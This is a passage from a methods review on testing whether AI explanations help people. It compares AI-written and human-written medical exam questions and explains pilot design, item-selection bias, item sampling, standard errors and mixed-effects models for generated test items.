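Here M₁ is the average score on the other 19 items among people who got this item right, M₀ is the average among those who got it wrong, s is the standard deviation of these scores, and p is the item's difficulty. For item A, if M₁ is 13.33, M₀ is 9.75 and s is 3.33, then r is 0.53. Ahmed and colleagues accept a top-minus-bottom difference above 0.20 for a practice exam and would normally want 0.30 for an exam that counts.

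Either measure is very rough for a single item in a small pilot. With 30 people, the top and bottom groups have eight members each, so an item with a true discrimination of 0.20 would score zero or below more than a quarter of the time. A negative value is a good reason to reread an item before deciding whether to delete it.

### AI-written and human-written questions in medical exams

In each of seven studies from 2025 and 2026, the same medical students or doctors answered both AI-written and human-written questions. None involved explanations, but they show how generated items perform with real test-takers.

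The study with the most test-takers, *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* (Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli, 2026), found the AI questions worse at separating stronger from weaker students. It gave 159 Australian students 25 questions from Microsoft Copilot and 25 from a paediatrician. Mean discrimination was 0.19 for the AI questions and 0.29 for the human ones, and three AI questions had negative values.

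*Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* (Sze, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a newer model and more editing. The researchers tested 73 doctors in Singapore on questions that ChatGPT-5.1 drafted and educators edited. Discrimination was 0.09 for these questions and 0.18 for the educators' own. The p-value for the difference was 0.04, above the stricter threshold of 0.025 that the researchers used because they ran two tests.

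Two other studies, *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues, 2026) and *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025), found the AI questions easier but about equally good at separating strong from weak test-takers (discrimination). Three studies found no significant difference in difficulty or discrimination: the one by Ahmed and colleagues, *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions* (Linde, Fichter and colleagues, 2026), and *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* (Hölzing, Meynhardt and colleagues, 2026).

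| Study | Test-takers | Items, AI + human | Share correct, AI / human | Discrimination, AI / human | Treatment of the AI drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and colleagues | 159 | 25 + 25 | 66% / 59% | 0.19 / 0.29 | Chosen from 120 for content, hardly edited |
| Sze and colleagues | 73 | 30 + 30 | 64% / 70% | 0.09 / 0.18 | Edited by educators |
| Laupichler and colleagues | 145 | 20 + 20 | 77% / 48% | 0.29 / 0.30 | Checked for accuracy, unedited |
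| Law and colleagues | 24 | 100 + 100 | 78% / 69% | 0.22 / 0.26 | Revised by ChatGPT after expert comments |
| Linde and colleagues | 128 | 24 + 24 | 67% / 65% | 0.29 / 0.27 | Screened by experts |
| Hölzing and colleagues | 157 | 15 + 14 | 79% / 81% | 0.08 / 0.09 | Reviewed by an education specialist |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 142 | 50 + 50 | No significant difference | No significant difference | 31% rejected, 47% modified |

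The discrimination values are comparable only within a row, because some studies use the difference between top and bottom groups and others a correlation.

### Why the exam studies disagree

The studies' results may differ less than their conclusions. Based on the published means and standard deviations, the 95% interval for AI minus human discrimination is about −0.19 to −0.01 for Knight and colleagues and about −0.05 to +0.09 for Linde and colleagues. The intervals for all six studies with numbers in the table include −0.04, which would mean slightly lower discrimination for the AI questions. The comparison is rough because the studies measured discrimination in two ways, but chance alone could explain much of the disagreement.

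More test-takers would not have made the results much more precise, because the studies compare two sets of questions and their precision depends heavily on how many questions each set contains. Law and colleagues had only 24 doctors but 100 questions of each kind, and their interval is about as narrow as that of Linde and colleagues, who had 128 people and 24 questions of each kind.

Expert editing does not explain the pattern either. Sze and colleagues found lower discrimination even after editing their AI questions, while Laupichler and colleagues found no shortfall in unedited ones. Editors may miss the flaws that make a question discriminate badly. Six of the AI questions in the Singapore study had negative discrimination, and five of them had at least three wrong options that hardly anyone chose. Tests of explanations often offer only two fixed answers, such as "real" and "false", so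 they are less likely to have this fault.

The choice of human-written questions also matters. In the study by Laupichler and colleagues, a single lecturer wrote them, and students got only 48% right. The 29-point gap may reflect this lecturer's standards as much as ChatGPT's questions. In the Hong Kong study by Law and colleagues, 26 experts wrote the human questions, and doctors answered them in the real exam, three weeks after answering the AI questions in a mock exam. The doctors had more time to study for the human questions and more reason to try hard, so the AI questions were probably even easier than the nine-point gap suggests.

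After seeing the results, Hölzing and colleagues dropped one expert question because its discrimination was −0.22, but they kept three AI questions with negative discrimination. Restoring the dropped question would lower the expert questions' mean discrimination from 0.09 to about 0.07, just below the AI questions' mean of 0.08. The difference is tiny either way, but a rule for removing questions should apply equally to both sets.

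Discrimination also depends on who takes the test. In Linde and colleagues' study, the AI questions had a discrimination of 0.29 in the whole sample but only 0.20 among students and 0.24 among physicians. Physicians knew more than students, so combining the groups widened the range of ability and made the same questions appear to discriminate better. Researchers should therefore pilot items on the kind of people they will recruit for the main study.

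Asking people for their opinion of the questions is no substitute for piloting them. The doctors in Singapore rated both sets of questions as equally clear. Linde and colleagues asked four experts to rate how suitable each question was for an exam and how good it was for teaching. The experts' agreement was 0.18 on suitability and 0.07 on teaching, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### A good exam item can be useless for testing explanations

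Exam writers want to know what people already know. In a test of explanations, researchers want to know whether people answer differently when they have an explanation. Suppose half of the recipients are strong and half are weak, and two items produce these results:

| | Item X | Item Y |
|---|---|---|
| Strong recipients, no explanation | 90% right | 50% right |
| Weak recipients, no explanation | 50% right | 50% right |
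| Strong recipients, with explanation | 90% right | 80% right |
| Weak recipients, with explanation | 50% right | 80% right |
| Strong minus weak, no explanation | 40 points | 0 points |
| Explanation gain | 0 points | 30 points |

Item X may depend on background knowledge that the explanation does not supply, whereas the explanation strongly affects answers to item Y. An exam writer would still keep X and discard Y, because X discriminates better between strong and weak test-takers. Researchers who select generated items by discrimination may therefore end up with a test that no explanation can influence.

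Discrimination is still useful for finding wrong answer keys, as long as researchers calculate it separately for people with and without explanations. If they pool the two groups and the explanations help, people with explanations will get most of the top scores. Items that the explanations make easier will then seem to separate strong from weak people when they really separate the two groups.

A pilot needs a group that sees no explanations to measure how hard the items themselves are, because explanations can change how often people answer correctly. In the first round of data collection by Shu and colleagues, people recognised AI-written texts 37% of the time with hints from GPT, 42% with hints from Claude and 47% with hints from Gemini. The texts came from one pool, so most of this difference probably comes from the hints.

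### What to include in the pilot

A pilot needs at least one group without explanations, one with them, and one for each control explanation. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random and not show anyone the same item twice.

It also helps to ask for reasons, as Hong and Roth did. Their participants had to say if they were only guessing. One participant noticed that the explanation assumed certain conditions and that the new question changed them, so the explanation gave no guidance. Another read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Because of that explanation, the participant changed a right answer to a wrong one. In both cases, the item may be fine and the explanation at fault, which researchers could not tell from the scores alone.

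### Do not keep the items with the largest gains

If researchers keep the items on which the tested explanations helped most in the pilot, they inflate the result, even if they don't intend to.

Suppose the true gain is five points on each of 100 items, and 20 people per group answer every item. The standard error of each item's measured gain is then about 15 points. If researchers keep the 50 items with the highest measured gains, those items will have an average gain of about 17 points in the pilot. With new participants, the average would fall to five. Adding the pilot answers to the main study would therefore inflate the final result.

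Testing new participants does not solve the problem if the true gain differs between items. Suppose it is ten points on half of the items and zero on the other half, for an average of five. After the same selection, the true average of the remaining items is about six. A larger pilot makes this worse because it identifies the favourable items more reliably. With 200 people per group, the true average of the selected items is about 8.5 points. The main study would then estimate that figure very precisely, although the explanations help by only five points on average across all the items.

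Researchers should write down their reasons for removing items before the pilot starts. Good reasons include a wrong answer key, a second defensible answer, missing information, or near-perfect scores when no explanation is shown. They must apply the same rules to original and shifted items, or the selection could change the difference in gains between the two.

Removing items that looked easy in the pilot makes the pilot scores on the rest too low, because it discards some items on which participants happened to do well and keeps some on which they happened to do badly. If researchers reuse the pilot answers as their baseline, they will underestimate accuracy without explanations and overestimate the gain from explanations. The main study therefore needs new participants both with and without explanations.

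If the researchers want only items that explanations can influence, they can select them using the good control explanation, which does not come from the explainer under test. They should then report that the measured gain applies to items of this kind, since real cases will include others.

### Language models as pilot participants

A pilot with 300 items, three groups and 20 answers per item in each group needs 18,000 answers. Language models could supply them quickly and cheaply, which would be very useful if they answered like people.

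*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) tested whether language models could replace people in pilots of exam questions, using 18 models and two datasets covering three academic subjects. It compared the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options with the responses of human test-takers. None of the models was reliable enough to do this.

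To test whether HD-RL needed human decisions, Shu and colleagues had Qwen 3.6 make as many decisions about texts and hints as their volunteers had made. They then trained one explainer on the volunteers' decisions and another on Qwen's, and tested both explainers on people.

| | Decisions by people | Decisions by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 51.3% | 76.4% |
| Decisions that match the most common answer for the same text and hints | 72.9% | 95.3% |
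| People's accuracy with the resulting explanations | 63.7% | 55.1% |

Qwen was much better at recognising AI writing than the people it replaced. An explainer trained on Qwen's decisions learns what helps readers who already have this skill, which most people lack.

Qwen also gave almost the same answer every time, while people often disagreed. Even the 72.9% overstates how much people agreed, because each combination of text and hints received only about four decisions, and four coin flips would match their own majority 69% of the time on average. If twenty answers from one model replaced answers from twenty people, most items would therefore seem either very easy or very hard, and there would be little variation in ability to calculate discrimination from.

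The prompt may partly explain why Qwen's answers differed from people's. Shu and colleagues describe Qwen as acting as a human decision-maker, but in the printed prompt they ask it only whether an AI or a human wrote the text, not what an ordinary reader would say. Asking for that prediction might bring the answers closer to people's, though the experiment did not test this.

HD-RL's simulator could predict most of people's decisions, so those decisions were not random. Researchers who already have thousands of human answers might use such a simulator to pilot more items of the same kind. Using it to pilot shifted items would be risky, because the training data lack people's reactions to them.

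### Agreement on a guess and agreement on logic

Hong and Roth compared a model's predictions with those of human participants on the same task, predicting GPT-4's answers to altered yes/no questions. The model's predictions matched the participants' 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them, where random guessing would match 50% of the time. Hong and Roth do not report how often two participants agreed with each other, so some of the disagreement may come from people's own inconsistency. Still, agreement this low is a weak basis for predicting how people will answer a particular item.

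The results of Chen and colleagues look much better for the models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 if two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Chen and colleagues used the yes/no questions of StrategyQA and a dataset called SHP, in which the model being explained chooses the better of two replies to a post.

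| Pair of judges | StrategyQA | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |
| A person and GPT-3 | 0.339 | 0.058 |

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of human annotators for the SHP dataset because it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. However, people hardly agreed with each other on that dataset, so GPT-4 only had to meet a low standard.

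If yes and no are equally common, 60% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.2, well below GPT-4's 0.486 on StrategyQA. The tasks probably explain much of this difference. Chen and colleagues' annotators applied strict rules of logical implication, whereas Hong and Roth's volunteers had to predict an answer every time, often from little evidence. GPT-4's agreement with trained annotators shows that it could apply a set of rules much as they did, but it is weaker evidence that a model can predict what untrained people will do.

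Results from models may also overstate how much explanations help people, as they did in Hong and Roth's study, although much of that difference seems to come from the scoring. A more capable model will not necessarily be a better stand-in for participants, since it may be able to answer even more questions that they cannot.

### Dividing the work

Language models are most useful before any participant sees the items. Researchers can prompt several models to answer each item, list the facts they used and identify any other defensible answers. If the models' answers differ or rely on a fact missing from the item, a person should read the item. Matching answers do not prove that the answer key is right, because the models may share a mistake.

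| Pilot question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Is a necessary fact missing, or do two facts contradict each other? | Models can flag the item, and a person confirms |
| Does the wording allow two answers? | Models can flag the item, and a person confirms |
| Does the good control explanation logically lead to the key? | Models can check this, and a person reads a sample |
| How many people answer correctly without help? | People |
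| Do people understand the explanation and use it? | People |
| Do people notice a give-away cue? | People |
| How large is the explanation gain? | People, in the main study |

Researchers can test how well the models catch faulty items by planting some. They might take 40 sound items, delete a necessary number from 20 and make the wording of the other 20 ambiguous. If the models flag 19 of the items with missing numbers but only 8 of the ambiguous ones, people still need to read every item for ambiguity.

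## How many generated items a test needs

After the pilot, researchers have to decide how many items to use in the main study. A different set of items would change the measured explanation gain just as a different group of participants would, though many researchers worry mainly about the number of participants. To learn whether explanations help with a whole class of cases, and not only with the 20 in the test, a researcher has to treat those 20 as a sample of that class.

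### Items as a sample

Psychologists first took this problem seriously in research on language. In 1973 Herbert Clark argued that words and sentences have peculiarities, just as participants do. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) describes how his argument changed the field's standards. If people recognise the verbs in an experiment faster than the nouns, the reason may be that they are verbs, or something about the few verbs the researcher picked. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) point out that nobody can test all possible words and sentences, so language materials are nearly always a sample. The forum posts or patients that a language model invents for a study are likewise a sample of those it could invent.

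Barr and colleagues give the example of a trial of two cat foods in which the same seven cats ate all 56 measured meals, so the trial provides less evidence than the number of meals might suggest. Similarly, if 200 people each judge the same 20 posts, the researcher gets 4,000 answers but has tested only 20 posts.

Outside language research, many psychologists kept averaging over their materials as if no others could have been used. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2012) showed that this can seriously bias the results. A later review by the same team, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), cites a meta-analysis of research on how people judge deception, in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets for them to judge.

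A whole line of research can depend on one set of items. Psychologists reported that groups make riskier decisions than individuals, an effect called the risky shift. According to *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, almost all of this work used a single sample of materials, which later proved highly unrepresentative. Repeating the experiments with more people but the same materials would not have exposed the problem.

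### The standard error of the gain

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to a group with explanations or a group without them, and both groups answer the same items. The variance of the estimated gain is then approximately

t²/I + 2p²/P + 2r²/(Pk).

Here I is the number of items, P the number of people per group and k the number of items each person answers. The standard deviation of the true gain across items is t, that of accuracy across people is p, and that of the remaining noise in a single answer is r. With t = 0.20 and an average gain of 10 points, explanations might raise accuracy by 30 points on one item and lower it by 10 on another.

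The formula adapts one from Judd and colleagues that assumes everyone answers every item. This version works when each person answers only some of the items, as long as every item gets about the same number of answers in each group.

The table uses the illustrative values t = 0.20, p = 0.10, r = 0.48, P = 200 and k = 10. None of them comes from a real test of explanations, though r = 0.48 is the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong answer when accuracy is 64%.

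| Part of the variance | 20 items | 400 items |
|---|---|---|
| Items, t²/I | 0.00200 | 0.00010 |
| People, 2p²/P | 0.00010 | 0.00010 |
| Remaining noise, 2r²/(Pk) | 0.00023 | 0.00023 |
| Total | 0.00233 | 0.00043 |
| Standard error (square root) | 0.048 | 0.021 |

The 95% interval extends about ten points either side of the estimate with 20 items and about four points with 400. Both tests use 4,000 answers in total, so the 400-item test takes no more of the participants' time. It collects five answers per item in each group instead of 100. Five answers give a very imprecise estimate for a single item, but the researcher wants the average over all the items.

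If the researcher compares the two groups' average scores and ignores the items, the calculation leaves out the first row. The standard error for the 20-item test then appears to be 0.018 instead of 0.048. If explanations make no difference on average across all items of this kind, this analysis would still find a significant effect about 46% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, uses simulations to show that standard tests can have this problem. In extreme cases, tests that accounted for variation among only participants or only items exceeded the intended error rate at least tenfold.

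More participants cannot make up for too few items. With 2,000 people per group instead of 200, the standard error for 20 items falls only from 0.048 to 0.045. Even with unlimited participants, the 20-item test would detect a true average gain of ten points only about 56% of the time. Judd and colleagues say this limit surprises many researchers, who expect enough participants to guarantee a conclusive result.

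Extra items also eventually help very little. With 200 people per group, an unlimited number of items would lower the standard error only from 0.021 to 0.018. Somebody has to check the answer key for every extra item, so beyond a few hundred items the money is probably better spent on participants or more careful checks.

A pilot can give a rough estimate of t. Measured gains vary more across items than true gains do, because each measurement contains chance error. In the pilot from the previous section, with 20 people per group, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 15 points. If the measured gains have a standard deviation of 25 points, t is about √(0.25² − 0.15²) = 0.20.

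Researchers could also make t smaller by making the items more alike. Judd and colleagues mention that researchers who study face perception often edit out facial hair and other peculiarities. The results are then more precise but apply only to faces edited that way. A strict template for generated items can have the same effect.

### Scenarios and generators

The figure of 0.021 assumes 400 unrelated items. OffTheRails also has 400 items, but they are eight versions each of 50 scenarios. If an explanation helps with one version of the story about the park, it will probably help with the others too. Let m be the number of versions per scenario and ρ the correlation between the gains on two versions of the same scenario. The effective number of items is

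I / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, again only an illustrative value, the 400 items count as 400 / (1 + 7 × 0.5), or about 89 independent items. The standard error is then about 0.028 instead of 0.021. More versions of each scenario would hardly help, because even an infinite number of versions of 50 scenarios would count as only 100 independent items. By the same calculation, the 5,000 theory-of-mind items in BigToM, which come from 200 stories, would count as about 385. Researchers who can check 400 items should therefore spread them over as many scenarios as possible.

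All 400 items may also come from one language model with one prompt. Researchers cannot learn how the results would differ with another generator by adding more of these items. The difference can be large. In Russell and colleagues' study, for example, one annotator's rules of thumb failed on articles by o1-pro.

If the average gain varies across generators with a standard deviation of g, using G generators adds g²/G to the variance of the estimated gain. Suppose g is five points. For a conclusion about generators in general, the standard error with 400 unrelated items from one generator is then 0.054 rather than 0.021. With 100 items from each of four generators, it is 0.032. The value of g is a guess that data from one generator cannot improve. Models also share many tendencies and errors, so four generators may provide less information than the formula implies.

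Tal Yarkoni made a more general version of this argument in 2022, warning that psychologists often draw conclusions much broader than the tasks, materials and settings they varied. A researcher who uses one generator can avoid this mistake by limiting the conclusion to that generator and prompt.

### HD-RL's model

In practice, researchers rarely work out the standard error by hand. They fit a *mixed-effects model*, which combines fixed effects, such as the average effect of an explanation, with random effects, which differ from person to person or from item to item. Shu and colleagues analysed their final experiment with people in this way. Their equation is

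log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β(method) + β(AI) × y + β(method × AI) × y + β(trial) × trial number + u(participant) + u(text),

where y is 1 for AI-written texts and 0 for human-written ones. The log-odds of a probability q are log(q / (1 − q)), so 50% corresponds to zero.

With the random effects at zero and the trial number at its average, the log-odds of a correct answer for HD-RL on human-written texts are β₀ = 0.688, which gives an accuracy of 66.6%. For AI-written texts and the explainer trained on a language model's decisions, the log-odds are 0.688 − 0.206 − 0.253 − 0.301 = −0.072, which gives 48.2%. Accuracy also rose by about two percentage points over ten trials (trial coefficient 0.009). A transfer test should therefore mix original and shifted items in random order, because practice could otherwise hide part of a drop in accuracy on the shifted items.

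The random effects in this model are *crossed*, meaning that each person judges many texts and many people judge each text. The u(participant) term allows some people to be better at the task than others, and u(text) allows some texts to be harder than others. But the model has no term that lets the advantage of one method over another vary from text to text, beyond the average difference between human and AI texts. This amounts to setting t to zero in the variance formula.

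That is risky in general, because in simulations by Barr and colleagues, models of this kind gave far too many false positives when the true effect differed between items. When each person sees one condition and each item appears in all conditions, Judd and colleagues recommend giving each item a random *intercept* for its difficulty and a random *slope* for the size of the effect on it.

The omission probably matters little for HD-RL. HD-RL beat the runner-up by 8.6 points, and the published p-value of 0.001 implies a standard error of about 2.6 points. The test used 678 texts, so if the advantage varied between texts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would rise only to about 2.7. It would still be only about 2.8 if the advantage were always the same for a Reddit post and its AI rewrite, leaving 339 independent units. With 20 texts, the same omission could have produced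 a false result. However, all the AI texts came from GPT-5.4, so the statistical model's intervals do not cover other generators.

### Adding the shift

A transfer test needs a term for the change in explanation gain between original and shifted items. Let E be +½ for people with explanations and −½ for those without, and let S be +½ for shifted items and −½ for original ones. The model is then

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁E + β₂S + β₃ES + (u₀ + u₁S) + (w₀ + w₁E).

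In log-odds, β₁ is the average gain, β₂ is the difference in difficulty between the two sets, and β₃ is the change in gain. Each person has their own u₀ and u₁, because some people may cope better than others with shifted items. Each item has its own w₀ and w₁, because explanations may help more with some items than with others. People have no random slope for E because each person is in only one group, and items have none for S because each item is either original or shifted.

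If one template supplies several items, the template needs its own random terms. In the notation of the R package lme4, the model for templates that supply both original and shifted items is

`correct ~ E * S + (S | person) + (E | item) + (E * S | template)`.

If each template supplies only one kind of item, the last term becomes `(E | template)`. With two or three generators, it is better to include the generator as a fixed effect that interacts with E and S, and to report results for each generator. A random effect would support conclusions about other generators, but two or three are too few to estimate well how much generators vary.

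A model with this many terms sometimes fails to produce stable estimates. When that happens, Judd and colleagues suggest removing the more complicated interactions that are unlikely to exist. The slope for items should stay, because without it the analysis would ignore t again.

Researchers also need to convert the log-odds results back into accuracy. Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 50% to 60% on the original items and from 80% to 85.7% on the shifted ones. Both gains equal about 0.41 in log-odds, so β₃ is zero, but in percentage points the gain falls from 10 to 5.7. Either scale is valid, but researchers should choose one before they see the results. If they define the change in gain in points, as in the first section, they should calculate it and its interval from the model's four predicted accuracies.

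The change in gain is harder to estimate than the gain, because it combines the errors of two gains. The next table again uses t = 0.20, r = 0.48 and 200 people per group, but each person now answers ten original and ten shifted items. The last column assumes that the shift affects everyone's accuracy equally, so differences between people cancel out.

| Unrelated items of each kind | Standard error of one gain | Standard error of the change in gain |
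|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8 points | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 2.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 400 | 2.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Unlimited | 1.8 points | 2.1 points |

In an example from the first section, the gain fell from ten points to two. A test with 20 items of each kind would detect a true drop of this size only about one time in five, while one with 400 of each would detect it almost nine times in ten.

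A test needs fewer items if each shifted item is a counterfactual variant of an original and the gains on the two are positively correlated, because part of the variation between items then cancels in the comparison. With 20 pairs and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the change in gain falls from 6.7 to 5.0 points. Related items make the average gain less certain, but they make the change in gain more certain when each pair has one original and one shifted item. New-domain items usually have no matching original, so a test with them needs more items.

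### What to fix before seeing the data

Because a new set of generated items takes little effort to produce, researchers can easily keep trying sets until one gives a significant result. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* discusses choosing items from a larger pool alongside other flexible decisions that can produce false positives, such as when to stop collecting data. If explanations have no effect and a researcher tests five independent sets of items at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

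Researchers can prevent this by registering a plan with a public archive before they collect answers. For generated items, the plan should include:

- **The shift:** how the shifted items differ from the originals, and how readers will confirm the difference.
- **The generator:** the exact model version, settings and prompts, the number of items to generate, and the rule for drawing the final set.
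- **The exclusion rules:** which faults remove an item or a participant, who decides, and whether that person knows the results.
- **The analysis:** the model, the scale for the change in gain, and the order in which to remove terms if the model fails.
- **The smallest drop in gain that would matter.**

The researchers should also deposit the finished items, since the same prompt may produce different ones next time and companies withdraw old models. Some archives can keep a registration private until the study is over.

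Registering predictions also makes surprises easier to recognise. Fränken and colleagues had registered their predictions about moral dilemmas, so they could not have claimed to have foreseen the unexpected result for causing harm.

The smallest drop that matters depends on how people will use the explanations. A hospital might accept a two-point drop on a new group of patients but not a five-point drop. Without such a limit, researchers may treat a non-significant drop as proof that the explanations transfer, even when the test was too small to detect a drop that matters.

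Suppose the limit is a drop of five points and the true gain does not change. A one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of ruling out a drop that large if the standard error of the change is about two points or less. With the illustrative values above and 400 unrelated items of each kind, reaching that standard error takes about 450 people per group. With fewer than about 200 such items of each kind, no number of participants would be enough.
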